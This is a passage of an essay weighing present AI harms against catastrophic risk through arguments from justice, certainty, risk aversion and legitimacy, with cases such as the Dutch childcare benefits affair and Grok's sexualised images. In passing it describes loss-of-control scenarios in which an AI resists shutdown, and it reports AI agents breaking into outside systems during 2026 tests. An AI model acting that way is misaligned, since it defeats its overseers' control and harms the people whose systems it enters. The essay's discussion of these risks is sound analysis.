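# Arguments for Putting Present AI Harms First That Do Not Assume AI Is Weak

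## The dispute over priorities and the role of AI capability in it

Artificial intelligence already harms people, and many researchers think that more advanced systems could one day kill or permanently disempower much of humanity. Money, research time and lawmakers' attention are limited, so people who work on AI disagree about which problem should come first. Some put the existing harms first because they doubt that AI is, or soon will be, powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Others argue that these harms should come first because they fall on people who are already badly off, because they are certain, because the victims are known, because remedies exist, or because the public never agreed to any other order of priorities. Fast progress in AI has made the doubts about its power harder to defend, but its effect on the other arguments is less obvious.

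### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Present harms are the injuries, losses and wrongs that deployed AI systems and their users are already causing. One example is the loss a pensioner suffers when a fraudster uses AI to fake her grandson's voice and talks her out of her savings.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI, through misuse or loss of human control, kills or permanently disempowers a very large part of humanity. Extinction is the extreme case. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe both routes in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In a typical misuse scenario, a small group uses AI to design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists attempts to shut it down. Unlike misuse, loss of control usually presupposes AI that at least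 matches people across a wide range of tasks.

Writers on all sides use "catastrophic" loosely, and the threshold matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks, and counted as catastrophic any outcome with, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even assuming practical countermeasures. Those figures are much higher than the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century that forecasters gave in an earlier tournament, but the two groups were estimating very different things, since a large enough financial loss would meet the panel's threshold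 and still leave humanity in full control of its future.

Only some present AI harms come from weak AI. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes harms of incompetence, such as those from predictive policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data, from harms of misdirected competence, where the system does its task well but the task itself is the problem. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers wished may still feed addiction or polarisation. More capable AI might reduce the harms caused by error, but it could well increase those caused by persuasion or surveillance.

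### The extinction statement and the replies

The dispute reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not rank extinction against present AI harms. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage AI is already doing, and the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks". Critics nevertheless read it as a ranking. Lazar, Howard and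 Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other AI risks were as important and more urgent. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" critique of language models, called the talk of existential threats a diversion. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that such talk fuels competition between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, describing such critics as wanting to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

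### What "priority" can mean

A priority claim is a claim that one group of problems should get the next unit of money, attention, research or legislation before another. People who say that present harms should come first often mean something else, or several things at once. They may mean that present harms should get more money and researchers in total than catastrophic risk. They may mean that present harms should get the next grant or hire, whatever the current totals. They may mean that laws on present harms should be passed first. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Or they may object to how much of the public conversation is about extinction.

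Putting present harms first in one of these senses does not require putting them first in the others. Someone could want most of the total budget to go to present harms but the next dollar to go to catastrophic risk, if she thought the existing budget neglected it. A legislature can deal with deepfakes first merely because that law is easier to draft. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues move between several of these senses in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, another reply to the extinction statement. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited capacity, funding has to follow priorities and attention is finite. These limits are real, but they do not show that the same ranking is right for every resource.

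Standard advice on risk divides at the same place. The ISO 31000 standard for risk management, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, tells organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to spread their effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a rule about totals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would rank research projects by how much each can be expected to reduce harm, and would give no category of harm an automatic preference. That rule is about the next unit. A huge risk that nobody can do anything about scores high on the ISO rule and zero on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Most arguments about AI priorities are easiest to assess as claims about the next unit, because nobody can spend the same dollar twice. (Whether attention to one problem in fact drains resources from the other is a separate, empirical matter.)

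### Two arguments for the same ranking

Capability skepticism is the view that AI systems lack, and will not soon gain, the abilities a catastrophe would require. The argument that runs through it goes like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would require abilities that today's systems lack.
2. AI systems will not gain those abilities soon.
3. A danger that cannot arise soon should wait behind harms that are happening now.
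4. So present harms should come first.

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) grants that generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. It ranks that problem below others because it considers such systems far off. As evidence, it cites diminishing returns from ever larger training runs, an OpenAI model that made up answers about 37% of the time, and a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that AI agents are close to doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary human technician.

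That assessment now looks wrong. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers. The same article reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 is sorting parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. One of the eleven fields they test is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

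These results are measured increases in what AI systems can do, not increases in the probability of catastrophe. The Firefox result is most relevant to misuse, but defenders can use the same model to find and fix vulnerabilities. A system that can sort car parts is still far from able to run mines and chip plants without people. The results do weaken the claim that AI will not gain dangerous abilities soon. Without that claim, the argument supports neither putting present harms first nor the opposite ranking.

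The other argument makes no mention of what AI can do:

1. Deployed AI systems, and the people who use them, are harming people now.
2. Something about these harms, or about the means of dealing with them, counts in favour of acting on them beyond what a comparison of expected damage would show.
3. That consideration is strong enough to outweigh whatever the size and probability of a catastrophe contribute on the other side.
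4. So present harms should come first.

The reason for putting present harms first might be justice, certainty, the fact that the victims are identifiable, tractability (how much good an additional effort would do), or democratic legitimacy. The claim that this reason outweighs the other considerations deserves suspicion, because anyone who makes that comparison has to have some view, stated or not, about how likely a catastrophe is.

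### Assuming that AI is highly capable

One can tell the two arguments apart by assuming that AI is highly capable, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether each argument still supports putting present harms first. "Highly capable" can mean generally better than people at almost any cognitive task, the standard that Richards and colleagues adopt for the sake of argument. A reason that still supports that priority under this assumption is a capability-independent ground. The argument from capability skepticism fails the test because the assumption contradicts one of its premises.

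Richards and colleagues deny that extinction by a rogue AI deserves to be a global priority, even if superintelligence arrives. They reason that AI depends on people for energy, raw materials and chips, and could do without people only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture all ran automatically. Every step towards such an economy would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. The argument therefore does not assume that AI is weak, but it does assume that catastrophe is improbable and would give advance warning. A reader who accepts the premise of superintelligence but puts the chance of disaster at one in ten cannot use the argument to rank present harms first. It also leaves out mass death from the misuse of less advanced AI, which Richards and colleagues accept is a real possibility.

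Swoboda and colleagues argue that relying on checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists underestimates what it could do. They say it could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, and persuade them to supply what it lacks. If they are right, the low probability depends on assuming a system rather less capable than the one Richards and colleagues stipulated.

There are, then, three different things that an argument might be independent of, and people often run them together.

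One question in the dispute is whether AI has a mind, but denying that it does settles very little about priorities. A Brookings commentary cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models have none. Yet the same commentary warns that a badly specified task could go seriously wrong even if the system lacks genuine free will and autonomy. A voice-cloning scam can take a pensioner's savings whether or not the software feels anything, and an engineered pathogen would be just as lethal either way.

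Another is how capable AI is, which is what the test varies.

The last is how probable or how near a catastrophe is. One can accept that AI will be extremely capable and still doubt that capable systems would seize power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explicitly connects doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe to the relative priority of immediate and distant harms. Nearness is a separate question from likelihood, since a distant disaster may be almost certain and an imminent one very unlikely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the chains of reasoning that speakers use in disputes about AI risk, lists a distant timeline as a separate reason. On that reasoning, if the danger is centuries away, action now will probably not affect the outcome, and later generations will be better placed to act.

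### Where each ground enters the judgment

In its plainest form, the value of the next unit of effort is a product:

value = weight of the harm × reduction in its probability that the unit buys

In an invented example, a million dollars spent on auditing a hospital's triage software would almost certainly save ten lives. The same million spent on research into loss of control would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by one in ten million, which saves a hundred expected lives. Assuming that AI is highly capable does not change the audit's ten lives, but it may raise the one-in-ten-million figure, because there is more danger to remove, or lower it, if such capable systems would defeat any safeguard the research could produce.

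Appeals to justice change how much weight the deaths receive. If the ten patients belong to a group that hospitals have long served badly, their deaths may deserve extra weight, though they would have to count for more than ten times as much to reverse this result. The appeal to identifiable victims also changes the weight, on the ground that we owe more to people we can identify than to people who are only a statistic.

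An appeal to certainty changes how probability affects priorities without changing the weight given to each harm. A funder may accept both figures and still refuse to give up ten nearly certain rescues for a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a billion deaths. She is then rejecting the rule that one should rank options by multiplying the number of lives saved by the probability of saving them.

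Someone arguing from tractability can accept the multiplication but dispute the estimated reduction in risk that goes into it. Nobody has measured how much a million dollars of research changes the chance of catastrophe. If it lowers that chance by one in a billion, the research saves one expected life, and the audit is the better use of the money.

The argument from legitimacy concerns whether a foundation, a company or a circle of experts may direct shared resources by its own estimates when the people who bear the consequences would choose otherwise. It does not require changing any of those estimates. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who otherwise judge research by the harm it prevents, accept that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction.

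## Justice: harms that fall on people who are already worse off

Much of the harm AI does today falls on people who were already worse off. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) reviewed studies of search engines, medicine, criminal risk scores and gender recognition. The systems failed in different ways, but they consistently did disproportionate harm to marginalized people. Pedestrian-detection software, for example, made more mistakes with dark-skinned people than with light-skinned people.

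In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) use findings of this kind to argue about priorities. They want the move to a society full of AI to be fair, above all to groups with a history of disadvantage, and they complain that talk of extinction pushes those groups' problems aside. Their main target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Effective altruists claim to weigh everyone's interests impartially, but Jecker and colleagues think the movement's interest in distant threats does nothing for people who are disadvantaged today. A shorter companion piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, calls for "AI justice" as well as AI safety, and for a world in which people living now can lead at least minimally good lives.

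Neither piece puts catastrophe last. *AI and the falling sky* ends by asking readers to take it seriously alongside other concerns, which is weaker than claiming that present harms should come first. The appeal to fairness doesn't depend on catastrophe being improbable, though Jecker and colleagues also use that claim. They cite a 2008 statement by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that AI is not an imminent catastrophic risk, and they suppose that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's survival.

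Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, separate values from probabilities in the same way for the whole field. They say AI ethics researchers care most about the people with the heaviest burdens, while alignment researchers want to protect the greatest number, including future generations. This difference doesn't depend on the odds each group gives to disaster. But Bristow and colleagues also think those odds are arguably one of the root disagreements. Someone with the values typical of AI ethics will usually share its low estimate of the danger, so an outsider can't easily tell whether her values or her estimate explains her priorities.

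"Justice" also covers several ideas that lead to different conclusions when present harms are weighed against a catastrophe. On a distributive argument, harms count for more when they fall on people who are worse off. On a structural argument, institutions that keep some groups beneath others are objectionable. On a corrective argument, whoever wrongs someone owes that person repair.

### Extra weight for the worse off

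The best-known form of the distributive argument is the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in the 1990s. It holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how she compares with others. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe, and they would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Unlike egalitarians who object to the gap between people as such, believers in the priority view don't have to say that a disaster which ruined the rich and helped nobody would be an improvement in one respect.

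One can write the view as a sum:

value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

Here w₁ is the well-being of the first person, w₂ that of the second and so on, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Suppose g is the square root. Raising someone from 16 to 25 then adds one unit of value, and so does raising someone else from 100 to 121, so a gain of nine for the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of 21 for the better-off one. The same goes for losses. The square root is only an illustration. Parfit left the amount of extra weight to judgement, and he accepted that a large enough benefit to the better off could outweigh a smaller one to the worse off.

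The philosopher David McCarthy, who defends the basic idea of the priority view but thinks the view as a whole fails, notes that early discussions of it mostly left out risk. Risk matters here because the comparison is between present harms and a catastrophe that may not happen. Someone with a comfortable life and a 1% chance of dying young in a catastrophe has good prospects, but if the catastrophe happens, she ends up among the worst off. So a supporter of the view has to decide whether to give extra weight to people with poor prospects or to people who end up badly off, and the second choice makes catastrophe count for more.

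### Institutions that keep groups down

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that theories of justice paid too much attention to who gets which goods. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) she described five forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism (treating the dominant group's outlook as the normal one) and violence. Ordinary rules and habits can subject a group to all five without anyone intending it. On this view, compensating a victim with money may leave the injustice in place.

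Birhane's account of AI draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan tradition that holds that people become who they are through their relations with others. She would start any remedy with the people a system harms most, partly because their experience makes them better at recognising the injustice. She is also sceptical of "debiasing", the technical correction of skewed data. An agency could correct every error in its data and still use the resulting tool to monitor and punish the same people. Birhane would first ask what the tool is for and who benefits from it.

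*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives an example of a bank that shows why better AI might not help. The bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, because the algorithm correctly predicts who will repay. Members of the minority are less likely to repay because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. A more capable system would make the same prediction more reliably.

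Some people will deny that this algorithm is biased, and the paper holds that one shouldn't impose egalitarian accounts of bias on those who reject them. The structural argument therefore rests on a contested moral premise, but it doesn't assume that AI is weak. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, puts the structural objection in terms of respect. It argues that an algorithm is unjust if people use it for ends that undermine patients' equal dignity, whether or not it is biased in the technical sense, and that it may also be unjust if those in charge dismiss the concerns of the people it affects.

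### What wrongdoers owe

Corrective justice goes back to Aristotle, who pictured a judge restoring the balance between two people after one has wronged the other. The person who did the wrong owes repair to the person who suffered it. A driver who smashes a shop window owes the shopkeeper a new one, even if the shopkeeper is rich and the money would save a life if given to a malaria charity.

Corrective justice is owed to anyone who has been wronged, whether or not they are worse off, but in practice poor people find it harder to avoid being wronged and harder to get redress. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects for reasons that track her race or gender. She usually has to prove the harm herself, and if the system gives no reasons, she may not even know that she has a complaint. Deepak P worries that official talk of "safe AI" is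 mostly about visible failures and could make systems that cause harms like hers seem respectable.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and pays more to low-income families. In 2013 the tax authority began using a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the score was high. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. The country's data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory.

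Most of the harm came from how officials treated parents after the check. They could demand back the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the childcare bill. They classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refused them a payment plan. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Parents who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text.

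Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025, around 70,000 had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Low earners, single parents and people with a migrant background were heavily over-represented.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised each victim a flat 30,000 euros and cancelled many of their debts. In 2022 it acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority. It handled claims for losses above the flat sum much more slowly. In 2025 thousands of parents were still waiting, and the government did not expect to finish before 2027.

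It is unclear how much of this harm AI caused. Many parents came under suspicion through manual investigations of childcare agencies, and nobody has cleanly separated their losses from those that began with a risk score. A harsh law and officials who presumed guilt would have ruined families without any software. Still, the model helped choose whom to investigate, and its technology was unremarkable in 2013. Serious injustice doesn't require advanced AI. A better model might have flagged fewer innocent parents, but those it still flagged would have faced the same officials under the same rule.

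On the distributive argument, the affair was wrong because a debt of 30,000 euros does far more damage to a single mother on a low wage than to a surgeon. By the same reasoning, the debt would be just as wrong if a typing error had caused it. The priority view applies across national borders, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank present AI harms first. Jecker and colleagues cite figures for Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access and the average household generates no digital data. If a euro does more for a destitute family there than for a family in Rotterdam, then on the priority view it should be spent in Mozambique, quite possibly on something unrelated to AI.

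The structural argument stays closer to the case. It is a criticism of a benefits office that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign and gave parents no effective way to respond. Deleting the nationality field would have changed little else. Compensation would also have changed little if the office still presumed guilt when the next family made a mistake on a form.

On the corrective argument, the Dutch state owes these parents money because it wronged them. The compensation scheme costs billions that could surely have done more good per euro elsewhere, but that doesn't reduce what the state owes.

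### Sexualised images on X

A more recent case depends on much newer technology. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

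Some of the targets were famous singers and politicians, to whom the priority view gives no extra weight. The structural argument fits their case better, because the practice makes being visible in public riskier for women as a group, rich or poor. The corrective argument also applies, both to the users who asked for the images and to the company that supplied them. The harm grew with the quality of the software, since fewer people would have bothered to make fakes with a cruder image generator, and fewer would have believed them.

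### Whether justice also counts against catastrophe

A catastrophe would hit poor people too, probably first and hardest. If someone released a pathogen designed with AI, people without a functioning hospital nearby would be the least likely to survive. They would also have had the least say in whether to build the AI used to design it.

This takes away much of the distributive argument's force. Suppose that a death among the badly off counts three times as much as a death among the comfortable, and that everyone killed by some present harm is badly off. It would be a mistake to conclude that the weighting triples the importance of the present harm relative to the catastrophe. If half of the catastrophe's victims are badly off as well, their deaths have an average weight of two. The relative advantage of the present harm is then three to two. (Whether an advantage of that size could ever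 outweigh the scale of a catastrophe is a further question.)

Parfit distinguished people whose lives go worse as a whole from people who are worse off at a particular time, and he did not settle which group should get extra weight. If whole lives are what matters, a rich child who dies at five has had less of a life than a poor woman who lives to seventy, so a catastrophe that kills children would put many children from well-off families among the worst off.

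People who put present harms first can reply that helping disadvantaged people now also protects them later. Jecker and colleagues mention a standard formula from hazard analysis, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Better clinics and stronger public institutions reduce vulnerability to many disasters at once. Jecker and colleagues add that solidarity among people living now could make the world better at dealing with existential threats. This reply seems right for a pandemic that most people survive, but it is much less convincing for loss of control to an AI system, which clinics could do nothing about. It also defends present spending by its effect on catastrophe, which is a different argument from the one about justice.

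*A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary on *AI and the falling sky*, argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, let abstract and uncertain benefits to an infinite number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive today. Jecker and colleagues argue that people are not wronged by never coming to exist. Both points may be correct, but neither addresses the risk that a catastrophe could kill the eight billion people already alive.

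The corrective argument is stronger, because a duty of repair isn't just another benefit to weigh against the rest. The Dutch parents have a claim against a state that has already wronged them. The victims of a future AI catastrophe have no such claim yet, because the catastrophe hasn't happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. So corrective justice seems, at first, to give present harms priority however many future deaths we estimate.

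### Imposing risk as a present wrong

The objection to that conclusion is that the wrong may already have happened. Suppose a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, and the chamber is empty. She wakes up unhurt and never finds out. Most people think that he wronged her anyway. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Exposing someone to a serious risk of death, without her consent and without adequate justification, wrongs her even if the risk never materialises.
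2. Companies that build the most capable AI systems are exposing nearly everyone alive to such a risk, and almost none of those people agreed to it.
3. No adequate justification is available.
4. So those companies are wronging nearly everyone now, including the people who are worst off.

If this is sound, catastrophic risk involves a present injustice as well as a possible future one, and the corrective argument supports reducing that risk as well as addressing present harms. The structural argument also partly supports reducing catastrophic risk, since a billion poor people whose survival depends on decisions made in a few boardrooms are powerless in very much the sense Young meant.

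Philosophers disagree about the opening premise. Stephen Perry has argued that a risk is not itself a harm, and it is hard to say what the sleeping stranger lost. John Oberdiek argues that she lost some of her freedom, because someone who imposes a risk removes options that would have been safe, much as a hidden trap does even if nobody steps in it. His account seems to explain better what is wrong in the revolver case, because it applies even if nobody is injured.

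Without qualifications, though, the premise would forbid driving to work. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by others and allows exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social practice that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians bear some risk from cars and get ambulances and deliveries in return. AI developers could claim the same exception. Jecker and colleagues themselves list large possible benefits of AI, including two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023. But a family that can't afford the drugs gets the risk without the benefit, so even the best defence of the companies depends on how the benefits and risks are distributed.

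Whether the companies really impose a serious risk is of course disputed, and a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will reject the claim that they do. Assuming that AI is highly capable doesn't settle the matter for her. (How strongly any one person can complain about a small chance of dying is a separate difficulty.)

Those who want to keep present harms first could most plausibly reply that imposing the risk is wrong but creates nothing to repair. The man holding a revolver to the stranger's head owes it to her to stop, but she has no medical bills for him to pay. The Dutch parents lost money and homes, and somebody has to compensate them. This reply preserves a special claim for people who have already suffered losses. However, a duty to stop is usually at least as strict as a duty to pay, and the man with the revolver should put it down before he settles any old debts.

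### Wrongdoers and funders

The corrective argument requires wrongdoers to compensate the people they harmed, even if the money could fund other valuable work. The Dutch government must not spend the parents' compensation on research into loss of control, however promising the research. An AI company that owes damages for a product that hurt people can't settle the debt by running an excellent safety team. If the company is also imposing an unjustified risk of catastrophe on the public, it has to both pay the damages and stop imposing the risk. A wealthy company can usually do both, and one that can't has a weak case for starting its next training run.

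A foundation that had nothing to do with the Dutch tax authority owes those parents no repair. It may have good reasons to help them, but they are the ordinary reasons for helping people in trouble, and they have to be weighed against every other use of its money. It also shouldn't be too quick to pay the compensation itself, because that would relieve the state of its debt. Paying for lawyers, investigators or access to the parents' files would put the cost back on the state and would probably help more families per euro.

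Young offers funders a broader form of responsibility. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she argued that people who take part in an unjust social process share a duty to help change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. Her standard example is someone who buys clothes made in a sweatshop. A foundation whose endowment consists of technology shares would be an obvious candidate for this duty. But Young left people a good deal of discretion over which injustices to work on, so someone who thinks a few companies are imposing a grave risk on everybody could choose to fund work on that risk.

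## Certainty: known harms against uncertain catastrophes

Fraudsters clone voices, and Dutch officials ruined families with some help from a risk-scoring model. We know these harms have happened, while the risk of a future catastrophe has to be estimated. Many people think this difference settles which problem should come first. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI by pointing to risks that are "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

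People who put known harms ahead of uncertain catastrophes may be making any of four arguments. They may think that a catastrophe is improbable, or that nobody knows how probable it is. They may think that sensible people ignore very small probabilities, however much is at stake. Or they may think it is better to be sure of doing some good than to gamble on doing a great deal.

The claims that catastrophe is improbable and that its probability is unknown are both claims about the evidence, so new evidence about what AI can do may undermine them. Ignoring tiny probabilities and preferring to be sure are rules for choosing, which no discovery about AI could refute. (A rule about tiny probabilities does stop applying once the probability is no longer tiny.)

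Lazar and colleagues rely on catastrophe being improbable, or at least distant, when they ask whether extinction from AI is as pressing as the pandemic, the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine or climate change. They also challenge the signatories of the extinction statement, arguing that anyone who thinks existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody should call for eliminating those systems instead of trying to make them safe. That was a reasonable challenge in May 2023, but it needs reassessing with each new generation of AI. Someone who grants that AI is highly capable but still thinks catastrophe unlikely needs evidence about whether AI can be controlled, and her argument then rests on a comparison of expected damage, no longer on the certainty of present harms.

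### Estimates that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, by deducing it from a trustworthy model, or by asking people to trust her judgement. Forecasters can combine counting and deduction for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI resembles no past event, and nobody has a working model of it, so forecasters can only ask people to trust their judgement.

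Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 vary widely. In a late 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling her apart from a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million predictions under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone who habitually overestimates the probability of rare disasters could therefore keep an excellent reputation for life.

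The two central uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Assuming that AI is highly capable removes much of the doubt about the first, but not about the second. AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, but nobody can estimate the odds of extinction from a handful of incidents.

This argument partly holds even if AI is assumed to be very capable, but it doesn't show that present harms should come first. If 3% is an unreliable figure, the right one could be 0.03% or 30%. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, and asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. For example, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely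 to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But these are reasons to lower the estimate, so the argument again depends on the claim that catastrophe is improbable. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, also disputes their conclusion in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), and holds that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful for policy.

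Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, could be a reason to put present harms first. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. A funder might likewise prefer a remedy whose effect researchers have measured to safety research whose effect is guesswork. But Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this reasoning works only if she dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution. The world's risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think that work to reduce it makes it more ambiguous. Her preference is then a form of wanting to be sure that she herself does some good.

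### The same caution applied to two different things

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a funder has to choose between two actions:

- Action A is certain to avert 1,000 grave present harms, each of which she counts as equal to a death.
- Action B lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000.

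A's expected value is 1,000 lives. B's is 8 billion divided by 100,000, or 80,000 lives. To choose A, the funder has to dispute the figures or stop ranking actions by expected value.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the best-known alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies it to donations. One puts the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement on it after multiplying by a weight:

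risk-weighted value = x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃)(x₃ − x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the value of the worst outcome, x₂ that of the next worst and so on, and p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂. The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected value. A cautious person gives each improvement less weight than its probability, for instance by using the square of the probability. Suppose an action will save ten lives for certain and has an even chance of saving ten more. Its expected value is 15 lives, but with squared probabilities it is worth 10 + ¼ × 10 = 12.5. Squaring keeps the arithmetic easy, but the theory does not require it.

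Our funder could apply this caution to the difference she makes. Economists and philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion, a preference for being sure that one's own action does some good, even when a gamble has higher expected value. Action B will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people. Squaring that chance gives 1 in 10 billion, so B is worth 0.8 of a life, while A is still worth 1,000 lives.

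Or she could apply the same caution to how the world turns out. Outcome risk aversion means giving extra weight to avoiding the worst ways the world as a whole could go. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if she does nothing. In the worst outcome nobody is left, and there is a 0.9 probability that 8 billion people are alive instead. Squaring that probability to reflect her caution gives 0.81, so the world's prospects are worth 6.48 billion lives. Action B raises the chance of survival to 0.90001, whose square is about 0.810018. That makes the world's prospects worth about 6,480,144,000 lives, so B adds about 144,000.

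| How the funder judges | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Squared probabilities, applied to the difference she makes | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Squared probabilities, applied to how the world turns out | 810 to 1,000 | about 144,000 |

(A falls to 810 in the last row if the people it saves would die in the catastrophe anyway.)

Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't favour either ranking. Buchak reaches a similar result by comparing a programme that does a small, sure amount of good with what she calls existential insurance, which slightly lowers the chance of something terrible. If the two have the same expected value, someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out prefers the insurance. That person could prefer the sure programme only if they also disliked ambiguity.

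The extra weight for B depends on some assumptions. If catastrophe were 90% likely, squaring would discount the small chance of survival and value B at about 16,000 lives, well below its expected value. The calculation also assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome. The same caution could lead someone who fears a future full of suffering more than extinction to care less about survival. Greaves and colleagues accept that outcome risk aversion can count for or against reducing extinction risk.

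### Wanting to be sure of having helped

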